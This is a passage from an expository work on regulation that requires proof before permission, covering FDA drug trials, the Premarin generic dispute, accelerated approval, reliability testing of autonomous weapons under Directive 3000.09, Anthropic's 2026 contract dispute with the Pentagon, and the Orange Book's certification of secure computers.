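Drug companies paid for most of the trials themselves. They could usually afford to, because a patent let a successful company charge high prices for years without competition. University hospitals ran many of the early studies. Later, an industry grew up around the legal requirement, and companies increasingly hired specialist contractors such as Quintiles, founded in 1982, to recruit patients, monitor hospitals and analyse results. Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated that the median trial used to support the approval of drugs in 2015 and 2016 cost $19 million.

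A company that tests its own product has reason to choose a comparison that favors it, though FDA reviewers can examine the trial's design and underlying data. Nobody has much reason to pay for a trial of an unpatented drug, since every competitor would share the benefit.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure the wider cost. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is strongly critical of the agency, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model of how many new drugs companies would introduce each year, then compared its predictions with what happened after the amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Using this model, Peltzman attributed almost all of the fall to the new law.

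Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. Thalidomide had probably also made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required. Researchers using a model fitted to the boom years could easily mistake the end of the boom for an effect of regulation.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate the two by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold increase in the American figures alone.

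Counting drugs also treats a cure and a near-copy of an existing pill as equal. FDA officials maintained that the supply of important new medicines had held up and that most of the missing drugs would have added little. Peltzman, however, estimated that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962, because doctors soon stopped prescribing drugs that disappointed them. That is hard to believe, given that 1,051 products failed the efficacy review. Still, the amendments probably did some harm, and patients who died waiting for a delayed drug are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad one.

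### A drug whose active ingredients nobody could list

Premarin, a hormone drug, had passed the efficacy review. It relieves symptoms of menopause such as hot flushes and helps prevent osteoporosis, the thinning of the bones. Its maker, Wyeth-Ayerst, extracted it from the urine of pregnant mares. The Pharma Letter's *FDA Rejects Generic Premarin Challenge* (1997) reports that Premarin's patent had expired in 1971, yet it was the most widely prescribed drug in the United States, with eight million users and annual sales of $860 million.

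The maker of a generic drug does not have to repeat the original drug's trials to get approval. It must show that the copy has the same active ingredients and is bioequivalent, which roughly means that the body absorbs those ingredients to the same extent and at the same rate. This is simple for most drugs, because they have one active ingredient and chemists know exactly what it is.

Premarin contains at least ten estrogens, which are closely related hormones, along with other substances. On 5 May 1997 the FDA announced that it would not approve synthetic copies until someone had defined Premarin's active ingredients well enough to compare them with those in a copy. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, gave the reasons in *Approvability of a Synthetic Generic Version of Premarin* (1997).

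Everyone agreed that the two most abundant ingredients, estrone sulfate and equilin sulfate, were active. The dispute was mainly about a third estrogen, delta-8,9-dehydroestrone sulfate, or DHES. A standard 0.625-milligram tablet contains about 0.37 milligrams of estrone sulfate but only about 0.026 milligrams of DHES, roughly one-fourteenth as much.

The body changes these proportions by converting each estrogen into other forms, some much more potent. In a study that Wyeth-Ayerst submitted, women took Premarin for a week, and the level of the free active form of DHES in their blood was about half that of the equivalent form of estrone. Milligram for milligram, DHES had therefore produced about seven times as much of its active form as estrone had. The FDA called the finding "completely unexpected".

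A high level in the blood does not prove that a substance matters, because it might be weak. The agency tried several ways of estimating how much DHES contributed to the drug's estrogenic strength:

- Tests on human cells and hormone receptors, combined with the blood measurements, suggested 2.8 to 6.5 percent of the total.
- Two small studies in women suggested about 9 percent of the combined effect of the three estrogens, at least on the pituitary gland.
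- Simply assuming that the active forms of all three were equally potent gave 16 to 26 percent.

None of these estimates was reliable. The studies in women had no proper controls, and the cell tests disagreed with each other. One cell test predicted that equilin would be no stronger than estrone, but studies in women had found it about five times stronger. The estimates also did not show whether DHES benefited bone.

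For a generic, the FDA counted a substance as an active ingredient only if it made a "clinically meaningful contribution" to the drug's effect, but it gave no percentage at which a contribution became meaningful. The milestone therefore lacked a pass mark as well as a measurement, and even an exact figure for a substance's contribution would not have settled whether it was an active ingredient.

### Wyeth-Ayerst's petition

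Wyeth-Ayerst brought the question of DHES to the FDA in November 1994, when it filed a citizen petition asking the agency not to approve any generic without DHES. Anyone can file such a petition to ask the agency to change its rules. The company at first called DHES an essential ingredient but not an active one, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Handling of Issues*. In December 1996 it amended the petition to call DHES active.

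Two much smaller companies, Duramed and Barr, were by then working on a synthetic version. On the Issues Magazine's *The Bitter Pill* reports that they had designed it around the FDA's 1991 position that a generic needed only estrone and equilin as active ingredients. It adds that Duramed could not reproduce DHES, on which Wyeth held a patent. If the FDA required DHES, Wyeth would regain some of the protection it had lost when the patent on Premarin expired.

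Wyeth-Ayerst also looked for allies. On the Issues Magazine describes donations to women's and health groups that then supported the company's position. Pink Sheet's *Wyeth-Ayerst Conjugated Estrogens Fight Takes on Congressional Flavor* reports that at least eight members of Congress wrote to the FDA within a month with concerns about a generic. With $860 million in annual sales, the company could spend heavily on such a campaign and still profit if the campaign delayed competition by a few months.

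In July 1995, after two days reviewing the evidence, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that there was not enough data to determine whether anything besides estrone and equilin had to be present. The generic companies and Wyeth-Ayerst could each cite this vote in their favor, because nobody had shown whether DHES was necessary. The result therefore depended on who bore the burden of proof, and the law on generics placed it on the company making the copy.

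### Did the FDA move the goalposts?

The standard certainly changed, and not only in 1997.

| Year | What a copy of Premarin had to match |
|---|---|
| 1970 | The US Pharmacopeia, which publishes quality standards for medicines, names two estrogens |
| 1982 | The Pharmacopeia declines the maker's request to add a third |
| 1991 | An FDA committee endorses three more as required contents, though not as active ingredients |
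| 1997 | The FDA decides that it cannot list the active ingredients, and that a copy must contain DHES unless someone shows that its effect is not meaningful |

The FDA had defended the two-ingredient standard for most of that time. In 1982 it opposed adding the third estrogen because it thought the substance was too weak to matter. According to The Pharma Letter's *Barr Wyeth-Ayerst's Premarin Battle*, DHES was still officially an impurity when the agency sent Wyeth-Ayerst a preliminary analysis, which it completed in November 1996. Six months later the agency refused to approve the generics.

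The Pharma Letter's *Duramed Takes on FDA Over Generic Premarin Block* reports that Duramed responded with its own petition, arguing that American law requires a label to state each active ingredient. If nobody knew Premarin's active ingredients, Duramed argued, the drug's label broke the law, and Wyeth's parent company should not get approval for new strengths or uses until it had identified the ingredients.

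The burden was unequal, because Premarin could stay on sale before anyone had worked out which of its components mattered, while a competitor had to work that out first. But the FDA had a good reason for the difference. The trials of Premarin had tested the whole mixture, so doctors knew that it worked even if nobody knew which components were responsible. A synthetic copy contained only the components its maker had chosen to include, so the trial results applied to it only if nothing important had been left out.

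By 1997 there was also good evidence that one estrogen could be strong in one tissue and weak in another. Researchers used to think that all estrogens did much the same thing, so that a chemist could add up their strengths and match the total. But in one study, Premarin was 1.4 times as potent as estrone sulfate at suppressing a pituitary hormone and 3.5 times as potent at raising a protein made in the liver. No single total can describe Premarin's strength, so a copy that matched it for hot flushes might not match it for bone.

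The rivals' strongest evidence was a trial of Estratab, a different product made from estrone and equilin. The lowest dose preserved bone density in women who also took calcium, although it contained less of both hormones than a generic Premarin would have had to contain. A two-ingredient copy would therefore probably have protected most women's bones. The FDA accepted much of this but answered that the law required a generic to have the same active ingredients, not merely a similar effect.

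That answer is right as a reading of the law, but the FDA had told companies for years which ingredients counted, and they, Duramed included, had spent money on that basis. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no misrepresentation in Wyeth-Ayerst's data, though the FDA had found weaknesses in the design of the company's studies. The Inspector General's office criticised the FDA for leaving the petition unresolved for more than two years and for having no policies or procedures for handling petitions.

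So the decision looks like a defensible response to new evidence rather than bad faith by the regulator. But Wyeth-Ayerst had chosen which evidence to produce. It paid for studies that made DHES look important, and had no reason to pay for one that might show a two-ingredient copy was just as good. A regulator that relies on company-funded research can judge every study honestly and still set a standard that favours the company.

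### Who would do the missing research

The FDA thought the work was feasible because the molecules were small enough for ordinary chemical analysis. It suggested that chemists could identify every component that made up at least 0.1 percent of the drug, work out which might be active, and test those against the whole product in women. Alternatively, a company could skip some of the chemistry and run a careful trial comparing several doses of its proposed mixture with the same doses of Premarin.

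Wyeth-Ayerst promised to characterise Premarin, according to Pink Sheet's *Wyeth-Ayerst Commits to Characterization of Premarin, FDA Says*. The company had the best access to the material and the most experience with it. It also had the most to lose from finishing, because a complete list of active ingredients would have shown competitors what a generic version had to contain. The FDA's decision set no deadline, and Premarin could stay on sale however long the work took.

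Duramed got around the condition by running its own clinical trial and applying for approval of its synthetic mixture as a new drug, under the rules that descended from the 1962 amendments. The FDA approved it as Cenestin in March 1999 for moderate to severe hot flushes, according to FDA's *Cenestin (synthetic conjugated estrogens, A)*. Duramed had to show that Cenestin was safe and effective, which by then could be done with well-known methods, but not that it was the same as Premarin.

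Cenestin reached the market, but with commercial disadvantages. Because it was not a generic, pharmacists could not simply substitute it when a doctor prescribed Premarin, and it was not initially approved for osteoporosis. Citeline's *Contraceptive Conjugation* says that Duramed "never recovered" from the fight, and Barr later bought the company.

The FDA would also consider a generic made from the same natural source before anyone had defined the active ingredients, provided that its maker knew the detailed chemical composition. If two companies extract the same mixture from the same kind of urine in the same way, both products should contain whatever makes it work. Barr tried this too, with the supplier Natural Biologics. But Wyeth's extraction process was a trade secret, and a federal judge in Minnesota concluded that the supplier could not have reproduced it by legitimate means, according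 to Pink Sheet. She permanently barred the supplier from using the process.

### A generic after 28 years

In November 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced the approval of a generic version of Premarin, which it described as the first in more than 30 years. The generic is from Ingenus Pharmaceuticals. According to its label, reproduced in Ingenus Pharmaceuticals' *Estrogens, Conjugated Tablet, Film Coated*, the estrogens come from the urine of pregnant mares. The approval therefore used the exception the FDA had described in 1997 and did not depend on anyone meeting the condition for synthetic copies.

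Chemists can now compare such mixtures in great detail. FDA's *Draft Guidance on Conjugated Estrogens* (2025), which covers generic versions of Premarin cream, recommends a method that separates the components and measures the mass of their molecules very precisely. Using this method, chemists found 48 steroid components consistently present in nine batches of the cream. A generic version should contain all 48. The Pharmacopeia names ten of these, including DHES, and the guidance identifies the others only by their mass and how long they take to pass through the equipment.

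This is a sensible test of whether two natural extracts match, and it makes DHES much less contentious, because a copy from the same source will contain it anyway. But matching the extracts does not show which of the 48 components treat hot flushes or protect bone. Premarin's label, in Pfizer's *Prescribing Information*, still lists two main estrogens and three "concomitant components", but not DHES. Showing that two mixtures are alike turned out to be enough for a generic, and identifying which components work lost much of its commercial importance.

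### Accelerated approval: permission first, proof later

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before its maker has proved that patients benefit. Under accelerated approval, the company shows that the drug improves a surrogate, a substitute measure (such as tumour size for a cancer drug) that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

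The approach began during the AIDS epidemic, when patients could not wait years for trials that measured deaths. It has saved lives, but surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because this seemed likely to prevent sudden death. Researchers then compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and preliminary results published in 1989 showed more deaths among the patients taking the drugs.

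After accelerated approval, the company already has permission to sell the drug. The confirmatory trial costs money and can only confirm that permission or put it at risk. Recruiting patients is also harder once a drug is on sale, because few people will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. A trial may therefore be slow for innocent reasons, but the company still earns money from the delay.

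In a September 2022 report, the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals through the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Some of these trials were more than five years late.

Even completed trials often fail to show that a drug helps patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them, yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval. It sometimes accepted improvement on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew, so the evidence companies eventually supplied could be weaker than the terms of accelerated approval had implied.

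Taking a drug off the market has been slow too. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the maker resisted withdrawal and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report on their progress every six months, and gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not carry out the trial diligently or if the trial does not confirm the drug's benefit. Requiring an early start is probably the most useful of these changes, because it applies while the company still needs the FDA's permission and before patients can get the drug outside the trial. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said it would generally want the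 trial to have begun enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date.

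## Autonomous weapons and the demand for proven reliability

Since 2012, the US military has made permission to build and use autonomous weapons depend partly on evidence that they are reliable, even though testers cannot count on conditions in war resembling those in their tests. A clinical trial can predict how well a drug will work because later patients are much like the ones in the trial, but an enemy will look for conditions that weapons testers never tried.

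The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select targets and use force against them without further action by a person. A missile that homes in on a tank a soldier picked is semi-autonomous, but a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, even if a soldier is watching and can call it off.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in both its original version (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012) and its revision (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), requires rigorous checks of hardware and software followed by realistic tests. Under the 2023 text, the checks and tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", stay within the time and area its commander intended, and rarely fail.

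Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops use it. In the first review they check that there are plans for adequate tests, and in the second they check the testing itself, the training of operators and a legal review. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The weapon is therefore prohibited until it is approved, but the officials who approve it work for the department that wants it.

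Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the reviewers themselves may request the waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver and the reasons for it within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

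It is hard to know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. If companies rarely have to pass the review, they have little reason to develop better tests for it.

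### Do the tests exist for systems that learn?

The 2023 directive seems to acknowledge that some tests were missing. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "the development of new methods" of verification and testing, and for the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive itself contains no such threshold. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so a weapon does not have to be as safe as one that never fires.

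Testing ordinary weapon software is hard, but engineers have a familiar method. They write down what the program should do, trace each requirement to a piece of code, and check that piece. A neural network that recognises tanks has no code that defines a tank, so testers mostly have to show it pictures and count its mistakes.

The directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that is not AI. But for the AI, officials first have to turn broad principles, such as being reliable and governable, into testable requirements.

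A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to prove reliable, because the version in battle would differ from the one testers had examined. Under the directive, the military must retest a weapon's critical safety features after its software changes, using the "best-available" methods. That requirement is sensible, but those methods may not be good enough to show that the weapon is safe.

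### Three million trials without a mistake

Suppose that a weapon has some unknown probability *p* of attacking the wrong target in any one engagement, and that testers run *n* independent trials without seeing it happen. A weapon with failure rate *p* gets through all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

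(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The same formula gave the earlier figures for AI evaluations and for escaped bacteria.

The table shows what this would mean for a test range running ten drones at once, day and night, in one-hour trials.

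| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 or 13 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 34 years |

If the weapon failed once during testing, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to show a failure rate below one in a million. A weapon whose true failure rate was one in a million would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. For a 95 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 58 million.

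The record of the Patriot air-defence system suggests that one failure in a million is not an excessive standard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board later estimated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistakes in a few million observations is a failure rate of around one in a million. Patriot would probably fall under the directive's exemption for supervised defences.

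Software engineers met this problem long before modern AI. They have aimed for at most one failure of a flight-critical airliner system in a billion ten-hour flights. By the formula above, a single test rig would have to run for about 3.4 million years to show that a system meets this target. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) concluded that no statistical method could avoid such impractically long testing, including methods that track how quickly a program's failure rate falls as engineers fix its bugs.

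They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, they would rarely fail together, just as few of Curtiss's bacteria could survive two separate defects. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that the versions fail independently could take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Neural networks trained on similar pictures would probably fail on the same cases too.

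Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. By their analysis, if someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one in two. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work and notes that an international standard for safety-related electronics also recognises the difficulty of demonstrating extremely high reliability by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

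### An enemy who looks for the mistake

The 3/*n* formula assumes that each trial is independent and that battle resembles the test. Both assumptions often fail for weapons. A drone tested in a desert may be used in snow, smoke or a city. Simulators can run 3 million trials cheaply, but if the simulator renders shadows incorrectly, every trial contains the same error. Each software change also makes the old trials less relevant, yet under the directive testers must confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed" on new data.

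A deeper problem is that enemy soldiers will certainly try to deceive a drone, a problem that Steward, the AI agent that runs a waterworks, does not have with chlorine. If one scene in a million contains a pattern of paint that makes the drone mistake a bus for a tank, testers who choose scenes at random will probably never find it. An enemy who does find it could paint it on every bus in a town, wait for the drone to attack them and film the result. The drone's failure rate in that town would then be close to 100%, even though the test result was accurate for the scenes tested.

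More random trials would help little. The Pentagon could instead pay skilled people to attack the drone's software, but as with AI models, a failed attack is only weak evidence that the software has no vulnerabilities. Using identical drones increases the danger, because an attack that works on one will work on all of them at once.

Commanders can make a weapon's reliability easier to test by narrowing its task. A missile that attacks only a known type of military radar, at sea, for an hour, will meet far fewer situations than a drone looking for armed people in a city. Tests could plausibly provide useful evidence of the missile's reliability, but deciding whether there was "sufficient confidence" in the drone would be largely a matter of judgement.

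### New deadlines and a smaller test office

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was therefore due in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. Yearly reviews are reasonable for a technology that changes this fast. But Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a hurried rewrite could compress testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. He warned that accidents with poorly tested weapons could kill American or allied troops, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such accidents.

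The Pentagon also wants to use these weapons soon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to reach an initial level of readiness by 1 October 2027. There is no comparable deadline for the missing test methods.

Some in Congress want to make the directive's requirements harder to remove. A defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June would write the review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's independent test office would have to make sure weapons worked against adaptive enemies, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also set up a repository of failures,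 unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision for testing, because weapons in service go through far more trials, in more varied conditions, than any test range can provide.

### The call for an international moratorium

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every country to halt the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots within its own territory until governments agreed on an international framework for such weapons. Lifting the moratorium therefore depended on an agreement between states, which they could reach without any progress in testing. Making the weapons perfectly reliable would not have been enough. No major military power adopted the moratorium.

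The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published a more detailed position in 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on the type of target, the area and duration of use, and use near civilians. In 2023 the committee's president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for a treaty by 2026.

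Governments have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic lists ten countries, including the United States, Russia and China, that are developing autonomous weapons and have consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement.

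The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not get one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) recounts that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused at the end to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

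Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called this "an empty agreement". It does keep the talks going, and a treaty without the main military powers might have achieved little. But countries can build the weapons while they talk, so a government that wants no treaty gains from every extension, and it can veto ending the talks. In California's exhaust programme, an outside inventor could break the deadlock by bringing a device to the state board. No outsider can do that in Geneva, because even a perfect test method would need every member's agreement.

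### Objections that testing could answer, and others

Some objections to autonomous weapons are predictions that they will perform badly, for example by mistaking civilians for soldiers, missing an attempt to surrender, or behaving unpredictably when two of them meet. Better tests could answer these objections, at least for narrow uses. A fair test would also compare the weapons with people, since soldiers kill civilians by mistake and sometimes on purpose. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge. If trials showed that he was right about some weapon, banning it would lead to more deaths.

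Other critics object to letting machines decide to kill, however reliable the machines are. They hold that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, and that killing people by algorithm violates their dignity even when the algorithm picks the right people. Heyns took this objection seriously, and wrote that if it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify their use. The Red Cross's recommended ban on weapons that target people also rests largely on ethics. Its recommended ban on unpredictable weapons rests on the limits of what people can know about how a weapon will behave, so a successful test would weaken the case for that ban but not for the other.

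Testing solves only part of the problem of responsibility. If a drone kills a family because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen, it may be unfair to punish either the commander or the programmer. Testing helps because a commander who knows that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in a thousand times, and uses it anyway, has accepted that risk. But somebody must still write the law that holds the commander responsible.

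Better testing could even strengthen the objection that leaders will start wars more readily when they can send machines instead of soldiers. A reliable weapon makes that choice easier than an unreliable one.

Somebody who thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself, but campaigns for a ban "until the weapons are reliable", will have to accept the weapons once they pass a good enough test or else ask for a new condition. If they ask for a new condition, opponents could reasonably suspect that the campaign had never cared about reliability. An honest drafter would seek a permanent ban on weapons they object to morally, and set a reliability condition only for weapons they would accept if they worked.

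### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a reliability condition on the military. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract but did not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions.

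The company gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which no improvement in Claude would change. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on weapons, the company argued AI was not yet reliable enough. Amodei wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable. So the restriction on weapons was a prohibited-until rule, in a contract instead of a law. Anthropic would have decided when AI had become reliable enough, just as it decides when its own release conditions are met.

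The Pentagon objected to giving a company that power. Armed forces already answer to the law, Congress and their own directive, while a supplier's executives are not accountable to the people the armed forces protect. The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability. A commander who depends on a model does need to know when it will refuse, and Hegseth contended that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model shut down unexpectedly.

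Anthropic had a good answer on the narrower question of the weapons themselves. The statistics above suggest that nobody could have shown a general-purpose language model to be reliable in combat, and the company that trained it is well placed to know its weaknesses. The government's lawyers came close to conceding the point at a hearing in July, when they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model choose targets.

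Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, although the Pentagon could simply have bought a different model. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, which shows how little one supplier's condition can achieve when the customer has alternatives. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will remember that if they consider setting a similar condition.

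The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, the government-wide ban on Claude, and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking that it would sabotage its model. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

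On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to allow these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including review by the full court. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to select and attack targets, and the Pentagon did not have to produce a test that could settle the question.

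## Government certification of secure computers and cryptographic modules

The US Defense Department tried to certify secure software long before it wrote rules for autonomous weapons. In the 1960s its agencies began sharing large computers among many users, some without clearance for the secrets stored on the same machine. In 1970 a task force concluded that current technology could not protect those secrets. Two years later a second panel reported that teams trying to break into existing systems had always succeeded, and that the lack of a secure system was costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

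The US Department of Defense first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to set a standard for commercial products (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. The Orange Book later became a military standard that defence systems had to meet, according to the National Academies.

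The Orange Book had seven classes. Class D was for products that failed to meet the requirements of any other class. The table shows roughly what the other six required, along with Lipner's figures for the number of evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. These figures include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
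| C2 | The system also records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces labels such as "Secret" | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core simple enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with a formally verified design | 4 |

In the C classes, users decide who may see their files. From B1 up, the system also enforces the labels, so a faulty or malicious program cannot copy a Top Secret file into one that people with a lower clearance can read. The grades let agencies accept weaker evidence for less sensitive work, much as Switzerland later did with internet voting.

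### Proving the design but not the code

To reach A1, a developer had to link the security policy to the finished system in four steps:

1. Write a mathematical model of the policy and prove that it is consistent with its axioms.
2. Write a formal specification of the part of the system that enforces the policy.
3. Show that the specification satisfies the model, using formal proof where the tools allow it.
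4. Argue informally that the code matches the specification.

The developer also had to search for covert channels, which are ways to leak information through something other than a file or message. For example, one program can signal to another by varying how long it keeps the processor busy. Nobody could remove every covert channel from a shared computer, so the developer had to estimate how fast each one could leak data and justify leaving it in place.

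Early drafts included a higher class, A2, which required proof of the source code itself. The final version replaced it with a short discussion of systems beyond A1 and acknowledged that most of the further improvements were "beyond current technology". MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) report in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that highly trained specialists on one early project could verify perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify the 10,000-line security core of SCOMP, the Honeywell system that was the first to reach A1. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

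The computer scientists Robert Boyer and J Moore called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" to verify a design without showing that the running program followed it. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, thought proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He added that by the time anyone had finished a complete proof, the manufacturer would have moved on by three or four versions.

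Neumann's approach was probably the best available in the 1980s, but Boyer and Moore had identified a real danger. On one early project at the System Development Corporation, the code changed faster than the specification, and the team ended up deriving the specification from the code. The company later did better by training its programmers in formal notation and having its proof specialists check the code. AI has since made proofs about code much easier to produce, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows, but decades too late for the Orange Book.

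### Why so few products reached A1

SCOMP received its A1 rating in 1985. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, received the same rating in 1991. Its development had begun seven years earlier, and its evaluation took five years. Digital Equipment Corporation began planning a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but did not start full field tests until late 1989. It cancelled the project in 1990.

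Lipner, who managed the VAX project, cancelled it because he thought too few customers would buy the system. Many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations, and export controls would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 percent compared with a B3 rating, so the company stopped doing formal proofs.

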